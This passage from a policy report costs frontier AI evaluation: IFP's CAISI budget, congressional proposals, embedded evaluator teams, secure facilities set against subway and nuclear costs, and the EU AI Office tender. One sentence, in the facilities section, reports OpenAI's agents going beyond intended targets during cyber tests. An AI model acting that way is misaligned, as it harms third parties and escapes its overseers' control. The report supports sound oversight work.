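Illinois is repeating the European sequence on a small scale. The developers could all need the same scarce specialists in the same months, which would make some audits late or shallow, but there are too few developers to produce a backlog of thousands.

The FRONTIER Act's delayed start is a better design, but the European experience shows a weakness. Licensing the first IVO would start the countdown for all five to seven very large developers, even though that IVO might have room for only one of them. A trigger based on total capacity, such as enough qualified staff for every developer covered, would be harder to administer but much safer. The pace would also be demanding, because an IVO would have to produce two or three six-monthly reports on each developer in the 13 to 18 months that a notified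 body typically needs for one new certificate.

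## How much would enough capacity cost?

Estimates for a well-equipped American testing centre run from $67 million to $155 million a year, and the best documented is $84 million. Permanent teams inside five frontier developers would cost $10.5 million to $270 million a year, depending mostly on team size. The ranges are wide because the people making the estimates want the money to achieve different things.

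### The $84 million estimate

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year as a "limited" centre, or at least $84 million as an "equipped" one, to keep the government prepared for advances in AI. IFP based these figures on the staff it estimated the centre would need for each task assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so "enough" capacity here means enough to carry out those tasks.

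The model starts with a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest grade on the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Multiplying by 1.8 gives an all-in cost of $351,360, the source of the $350,000 rate in earlier estimates. The multiplier is based on the budget of NIST, where internal operations, excluding grants, research contracts and contracted services, cost about 1.78 times salaries. IFP uses the same rate for all staff but acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff.

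| Part of the equipped budget | Cost | People at $351,360 (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| *Four workstreams* | *$52.0 million* | *148* |
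| Support staff (the amount that makes the total fit) | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs plus overhead | $7.1 million | – |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs plus overhead | $5.7 million | – |
| **Total** | **$84 million** | **184** |

The support line is a reconstruction. IFP describes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would mean 15 to 25 people and a total of $74–79 million (author's arithmetic). Applying the ratio separately to two support teams, such as operations and leadership, would account for the remaining $5–10 million. The 10% for overhead may also count some costs twice, since the 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal operations. Removing the overhead would lower the total by about $7.6 million.

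The estimate seems about right or somewhat low compared with NIST's plans. The equipped centre would cost $456,000 per employee. NIST's proposed expansion of CAISI works out to $472,000 per new post, or $642,000 per full-time equivalent in its first year, and 184 people at those rates would cost $87 million or $118 million (author's arithmetic). The estimate also leaves out work that IFP expects other agencies to share, such as building tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

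Not all of the $84 million is for testing. The two workstreams that develop and run evaluations make up 74% of the $52 million before additions, or about $62 million of the total with their share of the additions included (author's arithmetic). Some of that $62 million goes to standards and tracking foreign AI. The $84 million total is close to UK AISI's budget of about $88 million, but this only weakly supports the estimate, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks.

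The limited centre would employ about 57 people on the same assumptions (author's arithmetic). It would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards, and send a small team to international standards bodies. It could do little to help intelligence agencies decide what to collect. The president's request of $27 million for 2027 would pay for roughly this version, but IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

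### Is 8% enough for computing?

Either staff or computing can limit how many evaluations a team completes. In the hypothetical 30-task evaluation described earlier, each new model took six person-months of staff time, so the 39 people who run evaluations could complete 78 a year if they did nothing else. A computing budget of $5.7 million allows $73,000 per evaluation. That is enough if running a model on a task costs less than about 7% of what it would cost to pay a person to do it (author's arithmetic). Redwood Research's estimate was 3%, so the computing budget looks adequate for now.

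If a model costs 3% as much as a person, the margin in the budget is gone once the average task takes a person 90 hours instead of 40. That would take seven or eight months if task lengths double every six or seven months (author's arithmetic). If a model ever cost as much as a person, computing for the 78 evaluations would cost $84 million, the centre's whole budget. Free access from developers could remove much of this cost, but the centre would then depend on them for that access.

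The formula is odd because it sets the computing budget as a percentage of staff costs. A pay rise would increase the computing budget even if models cost no more to run, and a sharp rise in the price of running models would leave it unchanged.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that at around $100 million a year, computing power is less of a constraint than scarce staff and classified computing environments. Evaluators mostly run models that others have already trained, which costs less than training them. Classified computing is harder to buy because it needs a secure site as well as processors. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, $5.7 million would rent about 217 processors for a full year (author's arithmetic), but ordinary rented machines are unsuitable for storing a developer's weights or running tests based on nuclear secrets.

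### How long do the tests last?

IFP expects that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the 70 people who build them could then move to other work, such as running them. The evaluations' long lifespan is the weakest assumption in the model. METR's own suite became unreliable for the strongest models in 2026. Similarly, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research.

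Shorter-lived tests wouldn't change the first year's budget, but they would greatly reduce what the centre produces later. Moving all 70 builders to running tests would raise capacity from 78 evaluations a year to 218 if the tests last, but if they wear out every year, the builders have to keep replacing them and capacity stays at 78 (author's arithmetic). A test for a known software backdoor may stay useful for years, while a test of whether a model can do a week's work may be obsolete by the next release.

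Ten suites like the hypothetical one would also need $5.4 million of human baselines, three-quarters of the contracts line. If task lengths kept doubling every six or seven months, baseline costs would rise 11 to 16 times in two years, and baselines for the same ten suites would cost $59–86 million (author's arithmetic). No centre would pay that, so centres would have to accept fewer tasks or less certain results.

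### The $850 million figure

IFP also says that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its testing centre if it matched the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its own. Applying the British share from the round totals used earlier (£66 million out of £1.3 trillion) to $7 trillion of federal spending gives only about $355 million. To get $850 million, the British total would have to be about £545 billion (author's arithmetic). IFP may have counted only the budgets that British departments control and left out most pensions, benefits and debt interest.

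Neither sum measures need, since both countries have the same few developers to evaluate. If Britain instead spent the same share of its budget on UK AISI as the United States spends on CAISI, UK AISI would get about £2 million a year, enough for eight people (author's arithmetic). IFP uses the figure to show that $84 million is modest and doesn't propose spending it.

### Other proposals for a public centre

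Proposals in Congress would provide between $10 million and $100 million a year. The highest figure is in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would authorise $100 million for CAISI in each of fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft would also let CAISI charge large frontier developers and IVOs fees, up to the cost of its work. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act.

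The $100 million has to cover more work than IFP's $84 million, because the draft gives CAISI 27 duties, including licensing IVOs, detecting synthetic content, studying the use of AI against fraud and listing occupations that need training. The section that creates the centre would also expire three years after enactment, which is a short time for an organisation that has to recruit specialists before it can test anything.

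The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep the centre for six years but authorises only $10 million, for fiscal 2027 alone, which is slightly less than CAISI's existing base. The bill expressly does not require companies to share data with the centre.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a part-time policy fellow, proposes the most expensive design. An enlarged centre called CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. It would test models for catastrophic risks, warn the president in an emergency, and host developers' weights on a cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 processors, secure enough to withstand attacks by hostile states. Spreading the set-up cost over five years brings the yearly total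 to $98–210 million (author's arithmetic). IFP's cost model has no separate line for set-up, which probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that a private organisation would run for the Department of Commerce. A prototype might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per employee. At $350,000 each, 700 staff would cost $245 million (author's arithmetic), so the comparison probably understates the cost of a large AI laboratory.

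| Proposal | Yearly sum | What it would be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | $10 million, fiscal 2027 only | Roughly the present CAISI |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million, fiscal 2027–2032 | Somewhat less than IFP's limited centre |
| IFP, limited | $26 million | Basic tests of new models for the gravest risks |
| National AI Laboratory, prototype | A few tens of millions of dollars | Showing that the arrangement works |
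| IFP, equipped | $84 million | Every readiness task in the AI Action Plan |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, fiscal 2027–2029 | 27 duties, including licensing IVOs |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million once | Secure tests on developers' weights, and emergency warnings |

### Finishing before a deadline

OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 implies a stricter definition of enough capacity. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects that this exception makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead.

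Under such a rule, the busiest month matters more than the yearly average. Suppose each model needs five evaluations of the hypothetical kind, or 30 person-months. The 39 people in IFP's equipped centre could test about 15 models a year. But if four developers submitted models in the same month, the team would need about three months to test them all. Finishing in one month would take 120 people and cost $42 million a year instead of $13.7 million (author's arithmetic). The extra people would have time for research between releases, but Congress would have to accept paying for spare capacity.

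Khan also questions whether the United States needs a private market of assessors. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too much work to do themselves, and she counts only about five frontier developers. A government team might start sooner and be easier to keep independent. She accepts that the work could grow as model versions and internal uses increase, which might justify using both government and private assessors.

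Cost strengthens her argument. IFP's team for developing evaluations and standards costs about $40 million a year, including its share of support, contracts and computing. Five private assessors each building tests on that scale would spend nearly $200 million a year in total (author's arithmetic). Some duplication is useful, because a second test can expose errors in the first, but five complete sets would be an expensive way to get that benefit.

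### Teams inside the developers

The embedded placements at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest a different estimate, based on the number of developers and the number of outsiders who should work inside each one. The table assumes five developers and uses the two staff rates from earlier estimates. The last column follows the author's earlier assumptions about the staff needed for each AI Assurance Level.

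| Evaluators at each developer | Total | Yearly cost at $350,000 | Yearly cost at $900,000 | What it might be enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | $10.5 million | $27 million | A few agreed questions at a time (part of AAL-2) |
| 15 | 75 | $26 million | $68 million | Continuous checks with full access (low end of AAL-3) |
| 30 | 150 | $53 million | $135 million | A larger AAL-3 team, or the smallest AAL-4 team |
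| 60 | 300 | $105 million | $270 million | Inspection that assumes the developer may cheat (AAL-4) |

Team size matters most because it is the least certain input. Starting from the cheapest case, $10.5 million, changing one input at a time gives these totals:

| Input | Change | New yearly total (author's arithmetic) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at each developer | 6 to 60 | $105 million | 10 times |
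| All-in cost per person | $350,000 to $900,000 | $27 million | 2.6 times |
| Developers | 5 to 8 | $16.8 million | 1.6 times |
| Support staff, contracts, computing and other overhead | None to IFP's rates | $17 million | 1.6 times |

Changing the first three together gives $432 million. Hiring would also be an obstacle, since even 300 evaluators would roughly equal the field's whole dedicated workforce at the start of 2026. Trying to hire them within a year would mostly move people between evaluation organizations and raise their pay.

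Embedded teams also need tests to run and somebody to develop new methods. Fifteen people at each of five developers, supported by one shared team on the scale of IFP's test builders, would cost about $66–107 million a year (author's arithmetic). This is close to the $84 million and $100 million proposals, but more than half of the evaluators would work inside the companies. Neither proposal provides for permanent teams there, so neither budget would also cover this arrangement.

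### The argument over six people

Krell, the security executive who said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, has seen the same problem in audits of large computer systems. He told Global Security Mag that two auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He still thinks it is better to have METR's team at Anthropic than not, but he regards it as a pilot and would judge Anthropic by whether the number of outsiders grows as its models become more capable.

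A rough calculation shows why the volume worries him. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's employees each write five pages a week that an evaluator ought to see. Six people reading 40 pages an hour would each need about 21 hours a week to read them all, over half of a normal working week (author's arithmetic). A team of 60 would need about two hours each. Evaluators can prioritize their reading by risk, so six people could still do useful work, but they would have to guess in advance where the problems were.

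Others quoted by Global Security Mag were more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped the arrangement would become standard among frontier developers. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security thought its value would depend on what the researchers could examine and whether their findings led to improvements.

OpenAI's placements raised the same dispute in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents its six-person, four-month project as a step towards fuller access, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also implies that more will follow. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised. An OpenAI spokesperson says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects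 to deepen these relationships over time.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks access is the main problem. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees tell outsiders what they are missing. If she is right, ten times the staff on the same access terms would provide much less than ten times the assurance.

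Calling a pilot a start is reasonable while nobody knows how large a team should be. It would become an excuse if team size stayed at six and nobody tried to find out. One way to find out would be to have two teams search the same systems separately. If one found ten weaknesses, the other found eight, and four were on both lists, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations would put the total at about 20. The teams would have found 14 and missed about six (author's arithmetic). The true number missed would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the same easy weaknesses.

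## What facilities are needed, and why do building costs differ between countries?

An evaluator that tests models over the internet needs little more than an office. One that stores developers' weights, works on classified risks or runs laboratory trials needs special premises, which might cost $36–63 million to build and equip (author's estimate). Subways and nuclear plants cost several times as much in some countries as in others. If the price of evaluators' buildings varied threefold between countries, a centre like IFP's, at $84 million, would cost up to 5% more a year. A centre designed to withstand attacks by hostile states could cost about 30% more.

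### What evaluators have to build or borrow

Few official cost figures exist, partly because governments are still working out what to build. The European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) has a budget of €1.5 million ($1.7 million), and its tasks include defining the expertise and infrastructure a full-scale facility would need. Such a facility would help national authorities check AI systems already on the market, so its final design may be a poor guide to what frontier evaluators need.

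The sums below are therefore the author's estimates, from assumed sizes and American unit prices.

| Facility | Assumed size | Cost to build or buy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers able to run large models | 512 processors at $40,000–60,000 each, including servers and networking | $20–31 million | Rent them for $13 million a year, or share a public supercomputer |
| A secure building for the computers | 0.77 megawatts at $10–15 million per megawatt | $8–12 million | Rent space in a secure data centre |
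| An isolated network for cyber tests | A few dozen servers | $0.5–1 million | Rent machines and block their outside connections |
| Rooms cleared for classified work | 10,000 square feet at $500–1,500 per square foot | $5–15 million | Borrow rooms from a security agency or national laboratory |
| A laboratory for low-risk biology | 3,000 square feet at $800–1,500 per square foot | $2.4–4.5 million | Rent one for $0.3 million a year |

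The $155–275 million set-up cost of CAISI+ is over four times as high. Its stronger security may explain much of the gap, but the estimates in the table could also be too low.

A model's weights have to fit in the processors' memory. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a server with eight processors, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, could hold it. At $3 an hour per processor, that server would cost about $210,000 a year to rent (author's arithmetic). Evaluators need more machines to run many attempts at once, or to test whether retraining removes a model's safeguards. They need none of these machines when the developer runs the model and gives them remote access.

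Buying the 512 processors and their building would cost as much as two to three years' rent if the machines ran constantly. If they ran half the time, it would cost as much as four to six years' rent, and by then the processors might be out of date (author's arithmetic, excluding electricity and staff). Renting is therefore better for most evaluators, unless security rules forbid it.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute shares computers with other researchers. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the country's AI Research Resource and exascale supercomputing programme. This is about 23 times its yearly budget, so it could not have bought the machines alone. If they last five years and the institute uses 1% of their capacity, its share is worth about £3 million a year (author's arithmetic). But a developer might refuse to store its model weights on shared machines.

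Isolation matters for cyber tests because the model has tools for breaking into computers and may go beyond the intended targets, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The hardware is cheap. Building the simulated network and checking that nothing can leave it would take two engineers. At the usual $350,000 each, they would cost $700,000 a year, about as much as the servers.

Work on nuclear or intelligence secrets must be done in rooms with controlled entry, alarms, protection against eavesdropping and separate computer networks. Security agencies already have such rooms. Borrowing one saves money, but the agency decides who may enter and when.

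Renting a laboratory for a short trial can cost far less than building one. In the laboratory trial that an earlier section priced at $620,000, 153 participants would spend a total of 6,120 hours at the bench, enough to keep 20 benches busy for about eight weeks. Renting 3,000 square feet for three months at $100 per square foot a year would add $75,000, while building the same laboratory at $1,000 per square foot would add $3 million (author's assumptions and arithmetic). Work with dangerous live pathogens would need a far more expensive laboratory, which is one reason to run trials with harmless substitutes.

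### Why a New York subway costs nine times as much

Frontier AI evaluators have built too few facilities to allow a comparison of building costs between countries. Subways are a useful substitute because public bodies buy them, the designs are complicated, and researchers have studied the costs closely. The Transit Costs Project (2023) has collected data on more than 900 projects in 59 countries. The United States is the sixth most expensive per kilometre, even though only 37% of its new track is in tunnels, compared with more than 65% in the five more expensive countries. Levinson reports in *Taking Taxpayers for a Ride* that American costs per kilometre are more than twice those of France, Japan, Canada and Sweden.

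The project's most detailed American case is the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway. Construction cost $3.16 billion, and outside design and management added 21%, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion per kilometre for a line about 3 km long. The researchers put New York's costs at 8 to 12 times a baseline drawn mainly from Italy, Istanbul and Sweden, which would make the baseline about $105 million to $160 million per kilometre (author's arithmetic).

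| Cause | Multiplies cost by | What happened in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized stations | 2.06 | Excavations were 2 to 2.6 times as long as the platforms, compared with 1.03 to 1.2 times in the baseline cases |
| Non-standard designs | 1.35 | Each station had its own layout, and the three stations used two escalator contractors |
| Labour | 1.5 | Labour made up about half of construction costs, compared with about a quarter |
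| Procurement | 1.85 | Few firms competed, and those that did charged for risk, delay and red tape |
| Design and management | 1.2 | Outside firms received 21% of construction costs, compared with a typical 7–8% |

These factors multiply to about 9.3. Stations made up 77% of construction costs, and overbuilding had tripled their price. Stations of normal size would therefore have reduced a $100 bill to about $49, which gives a factor of roughly 2.06. For labour, an item might cost $25 in wages and $75 in everything else. If wages rise to $75, they make up half of a $150 total, which is 1.5 times the original. The researchers say the true labour factor could be from 1.3 to 1.7. The procurement factor is harder to check because contracts don't list the cost of secrecy or poor competition as a separate item.

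Several of these problems get worse when the buyer has little in-house expertise. Boston's transit agency had only four to six full-time employees managing the extension of its Green Line, the largest project in its history. Consultants studied options that were obviously unworkable, including a tunnel under an existing right-of-way, and nobody at the agency could stop them. The first version of the project failed as its costs grew, and the agency then hired a manager who built an internal team. Milan has used the same city-owned engineering firm since 1955. Low-cost cities also hire consultants, but they have public employees who know what to ask for.

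Governments often try to protect themselves by making the contractor responsible for unexpected costs. Contractors then raise their bids to cover the risk, and the government may still end up bearing it. Maryland tried this with its Purple Line, but costs rose so much that the private consortium left and collected $250 million. Turkey, Italy and Spain instead use official benchmark prices for each item, so both sides can see what a change should cost.

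The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Understanding the Drivers of Transit Construction Costs in Canada*, by Mok, Chitti and Shalaby, compares projects around Toronto with others abroad. The abstract carried by Global Mass Transit lists design choices, procurement, risk management and external constraints as the main causes of higher costs. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, though both had to rely on judgement to divide the costs among causes.

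### Nuclear plants in four countries

Nuclear construction is a closer match for evaluation in one respect, because regulators influence the design. It also has some of the largest cost differences in any industry.

| Country | Plant or estimate | Cost per kilowatt | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Hinkley Point C | £15,000 ($20,000) | Forecast, on the same price basis as Sizewell C |
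| Britain | Sizewell C | £11,900 ($15,900) | Forecast |
| United States | Vogtle 3 and 4 | $15,700 | Total cost of reactors that opened in 2023 and 2024 |
| United States | New pair of the same type | $7,821 | Official estimate without financing, 2023 prices |
| France | Flamanville 3 | €14,500 ($16,700) | Total cost, 2023 prices |
| France | Six planned EPR2 reactors | €7,400 ($8,500) | Forecast, 2020 prices |
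| South Korea | Typical new plant | $2,157–3,571 | Estimates for 2020 and 2021, the lower one without financing |

The author calculated all the figures except the $7,821 and the South Korean ones, using rates of $1.33 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro. The lower South Korean figure and the inputs for the American and French plants come from *Economics of Nuclear Power*, a guide by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The higher South Korean figure comes from the Asia Business Daily's *Preferred Negotiation Candidates Selected for June-July*.

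EDF, the French company building Hinkley Point C, raised its cost estimate from £18 billion in 2016 to £35 billion in February 2026, according to BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International specifies that the £35 billion is in 2015 prices, so it needs adjusting for inflation. The National Audit Office's *Government adopts novel finance structure for Sizewell C* gives the newer plant, Sizewell C, a baseline cost of £38.2 billion. World Nuclear News' *Risks of novel Sizewell C financing model must be monitored* puts this 22% below the lowest current estimate for Hinkley, which implies that Hinkley would cost about £49 billion on the same price basis (author's arithmetic). Majid's *UK ‘most expensive place in the world’ for nuclear* gives a similar figure of £48 billion.

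Hinkley costs roughly six to nine times as much per kilowatt as a South Korean plant. The true gap may be smaller, because the Korean figures are older and independent checks of Asian construction costs are scarce. But a similar gap exists within France. Silicon Continent's *European nuclear could be cheap* puts Flamanville 3 at $9,800–14,100 per kilowatt, depending on the source and whether financing is included, and the country's older reactors at $1,600–1,900, all in 2010 dollars. France's geography didn't change between the two, so the gap must partly reflect how the country designed and managed the work.

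*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) looks for that explanation in five decades of American data. Costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Building the same design again didn't lower them. For three of four standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was one of the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor could still differ in their sites and other parts of their construction. An earlier study cited in the paper found that standardisation did lower costs in France and the United States, so repetition probably helps only when most of the plant stays the same.

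From 1976 to 1987, indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings rather than the physical plant, caused 72% of the cost increase for one reactor type whose design had hardly changed. Builders had to redo work as rules and designs changed. According to one set of interviews, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, had too little space, or had to wait for other crews. At two recent American projects, crews installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

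Safety regulation caused only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. In a detailed model of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, safety checks that interrupted work accounted for about 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017. These interruptions included the arrival of the NRC's resident inspectors. The model covers only the building's direct costs, which made up 3–4% of a plant's total in the earlier years, so the 30% may not apply to the whole plant.

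### How much of the British premium comes from regulation?

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) treats regulation as central to Britain's decline. Fingleton led the taskforce that the prime minister asked to review nuclear rules, and its report calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It criticises overlapping regulators, decisions out of proportion to the risk, slow government departments and a shortage of experts. Regulators also rarely accept foreign test results, so a component with a good safety record abroad may need new tests in Britain.

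His clearest example is a backup control system at Hinkley. France accepted two protection systems for the original design, but Britain's expectations led to a third, which was not computerised. It needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor, and the equipment to cool them took up two more floors in the buildings that housed it. Designing the system took over a decade and, with the larger buildings, added hundreds of millions to the cost.

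This is a case of one late requirement spreading through a design. But even £900 million would be less than 2% of Hinkley's £49 billion (author's arithmetic), so it would take dozens of changes this expensive to explain the gap with South Korea. The delays such changes cause could matter more than their direct cost. Fingleton's remit was regulation, so his emphasis on it is unsurprising.

He also blames the companies. One told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it, though the regulator said nobody had asked. Modular manufacturing could have saved a lot of time and money. The government has accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle and intends to implement them by the end of 2027, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

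Sizewell C will test whether stable requirements lower costs. About 85% of its above-ground design is copied from Hinkley's, according to the National Audit Office's *Sizewell C* (2026). The forecast saving of 22% is plausible, but the National Audit Office warns that nobody has yet built a plant of this type without delays or cost increases. Construction should finish in 2039, so the final result will come too late to help anyone planning an evaluation centre now.

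### Which causes apply to evaluation facilities?

The buyer's own expertise almost certainly matters for evaluation facilities too. A government centre that had never run a secure cluster would have to ask its supplier how large and secure to make one, much as Boston relied on its consultants. Four experienced people working on the purchase for three years would cost $4.2 million, or 7–12% of the $36–63 million estimated above (author's arithmetic). A small project can't spread this cost over as large a budget as a subway can, but going without these staff could easily waste more money.

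Changing requirements during construction would also be expensive. If a centre decided halfway through to store developers' model weights, it might need more cooling, a larger power supply and stronger protection against intruders. Evaluators face this problem more than reactor builders do, because new models can change what evaluators need several times before a building is finished. They can limit the extra cost by renting, or by building in small sections that they can adapt later.

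Procurement practice should also affect the cost of fitting out an office, as it does the cost of digging a tunnel. A contractor that doesn't know which security rules will apply will charge for the uncertainty. Repeated approvals could add to the cost, for example if one agency refused to accept another's inspection of a classified room.

The costs of tunnelling and nuclear-grade concrete don't apply to evaluation facilities, and those of site labour hardly do. Most evaluators can fit out an existing building with a small crew, so they avoid the crowded sites where thousands of workers wait for each other. Overdesign applies in part. Evaluation centres have no equivalent of a metro station dug twice as long as its platforms, but a nervous buyer could easily put the whole staff in classified rooms when only a third need them.

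The rail factors give a rough upper limit on the cost difference for an evaluation facility. Procurement, non-standard designs, and design and management could also affect such a facility. They multiply to about 3.0, compared with about 3.1 for station size and labour (author's arithmetic), so they make up about half of New York's premium in multiplicative terms. A threefold difference is still a pessimistic assumption, because offices and laboratories are much more ordinary purchases than subways.

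### Data centres, electricity and grid connections

Data centres are the closest commercial equivalent of a secure cluster, and their construction costs vary much less between countries. Building one costs roughly $10–15 million per megawatt in most rich countries, with Tokyo and Zurich near the top. The United States, Britain, France and South Korea are probably within or close to that range (author's rough figures).

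Electricity prices vary more. The table shows the yearly bill for running the 512 processors constantly, at 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling.

| Country | Assumed industrial price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly bill (author's arithmetic) | Share of $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.08 | $0.5 million | 0.6% |
| South Korea | $0.13 | $0.9 million | 1.0% |
| France | $0.16 | $1.1 million | 1.3% |
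| Britain | $0.30 | $2.0 million | 2.4% |

The prices are the author's round figures, and actual contracts vary widely. At these prices, moving the cluster from Britain to the United States would save only about $1.5 million a year, which is a weak reason to move an evaluation centre. The price difference could decide where a developer trains its models, since a developer may use hundreds of megawatts.

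In crowded areas such as west London, Dublin and northern Virginia, a new large data centre may wait several years for a grid connection. France has set aside sites for faster connection, while South Korea requires a grid assessment for sites of 10 megawatts or more. The 0.77 megawatts an evaluator needs would usually fit within the supply of an existing data centre. According to Fingleton, Britain expects to need at least 6,000 megawatts of AI data centres by 2030, almost 8,000 times what an evaluator needs (author's arithmetic).

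A delay in opening a secure building could still cost more than expensive electricity. If 30 evaluators had to wait a year for the building and had no other useful work, their time would cost $10.5 million, about five times the British electricity bill (author's arithmetic). Temporary space in an existing secure building is therefore worth renting, even at a high price.

### How much of the total cost is exposed?

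The processors sell for similar prices in most rich countries, so national building costs mainly affect the secure building, the classified rooms and the laboratory. Together these cost $15–31 million. Spread over 15 years, that is $1.0–2.1 million a year, or 1–2.5% of IFP's $84 million budget. The table shows how a threefold rise in building prices would affect different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost before the rise | Extra yearly cost | Increase |
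|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tests and embedded teams | Any | Almost none beyond office rent | Near zero |
| IFP's equipped centre, with its own special premises | $84 million plus $1.0–2.1 million | $2.0–4.1 million | 2–5% |
| CAISI+, with set-up costs spread over five years | $98–210 million | $31–55 million | 26–32% |

The author calculated all the increases. The last row assumes that half of the set-up cost is for construction. This is a guess, because the total also covers equipment. The row also spreads the cost over five years, which overstates the annual cost of buildings, since they should last much longer than processors. If CAISI+ spread its construction costs over 15 years instead, the extra cost would fall to about $10–18 million a year.

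In the extreme case that offices carried the same ninefold premium as New York's subways, IFP's centre would cost at most about $17 million, or 20%, more a year. Under ordinary conditions, pay matters more. IFP's 184 staff cost $64.7 million a year, so a 10% difference in staff costs would change the budget by $6.5 million, more than a threefold difference in building prices would.

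## Who buys evaluations, who pays, and who chooses the evaluator?

Most evaluation contracts with published prices come from governments, and they are small. The AI Office's 2025 purchase, worth €9.08 million over about three years, would pay for roughly ten people. When developers commission evaluations, they usually both choose and pay the evaluator. A randomised trial of pollution audits in India found that auditors hired this way often reported false results, and that changing the auditors' terms prevented most of the false reporting.

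### The AI Office's €9.08 million tender

The AI Office has the power to evaluate general-purpose models, and in 2025 it looked for contractors to help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave advance notice of the tender that spring. The call appeared on 10 July with a deadline of 25 August, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian tender website Licitatia.ro. Bidders therefore had 46 days to form consortia and write proposals (author's arithmetic). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

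| Lot | Subject | Value | Contractors that have announced a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million ($2.1 million) | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0 million ($2.3 million) | – |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million ($2.1 million) | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million ($1.4 million) | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
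| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and threats to free speech | €1.2 million ($1.4 million) | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act over many steps | €1.08 million ($1.2 million) | – |

The lot values come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works in EU procurement support. They add up to €9.08 million, the same total as in the newsletter. The Romanian listing gives €9.33 million, with no explanation for the extra €250,000.

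The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes much the same work for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to model how a harm could occur and to set thresholds for concern. They then write new tests that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and draw up a standard procedure and report template. They also brief the office on new models and incidents. On request, they carry out complex evaluations, such as uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The thresholds are an important part of the purchase because a regulator has little use for a test score until someone decides which score is too high.

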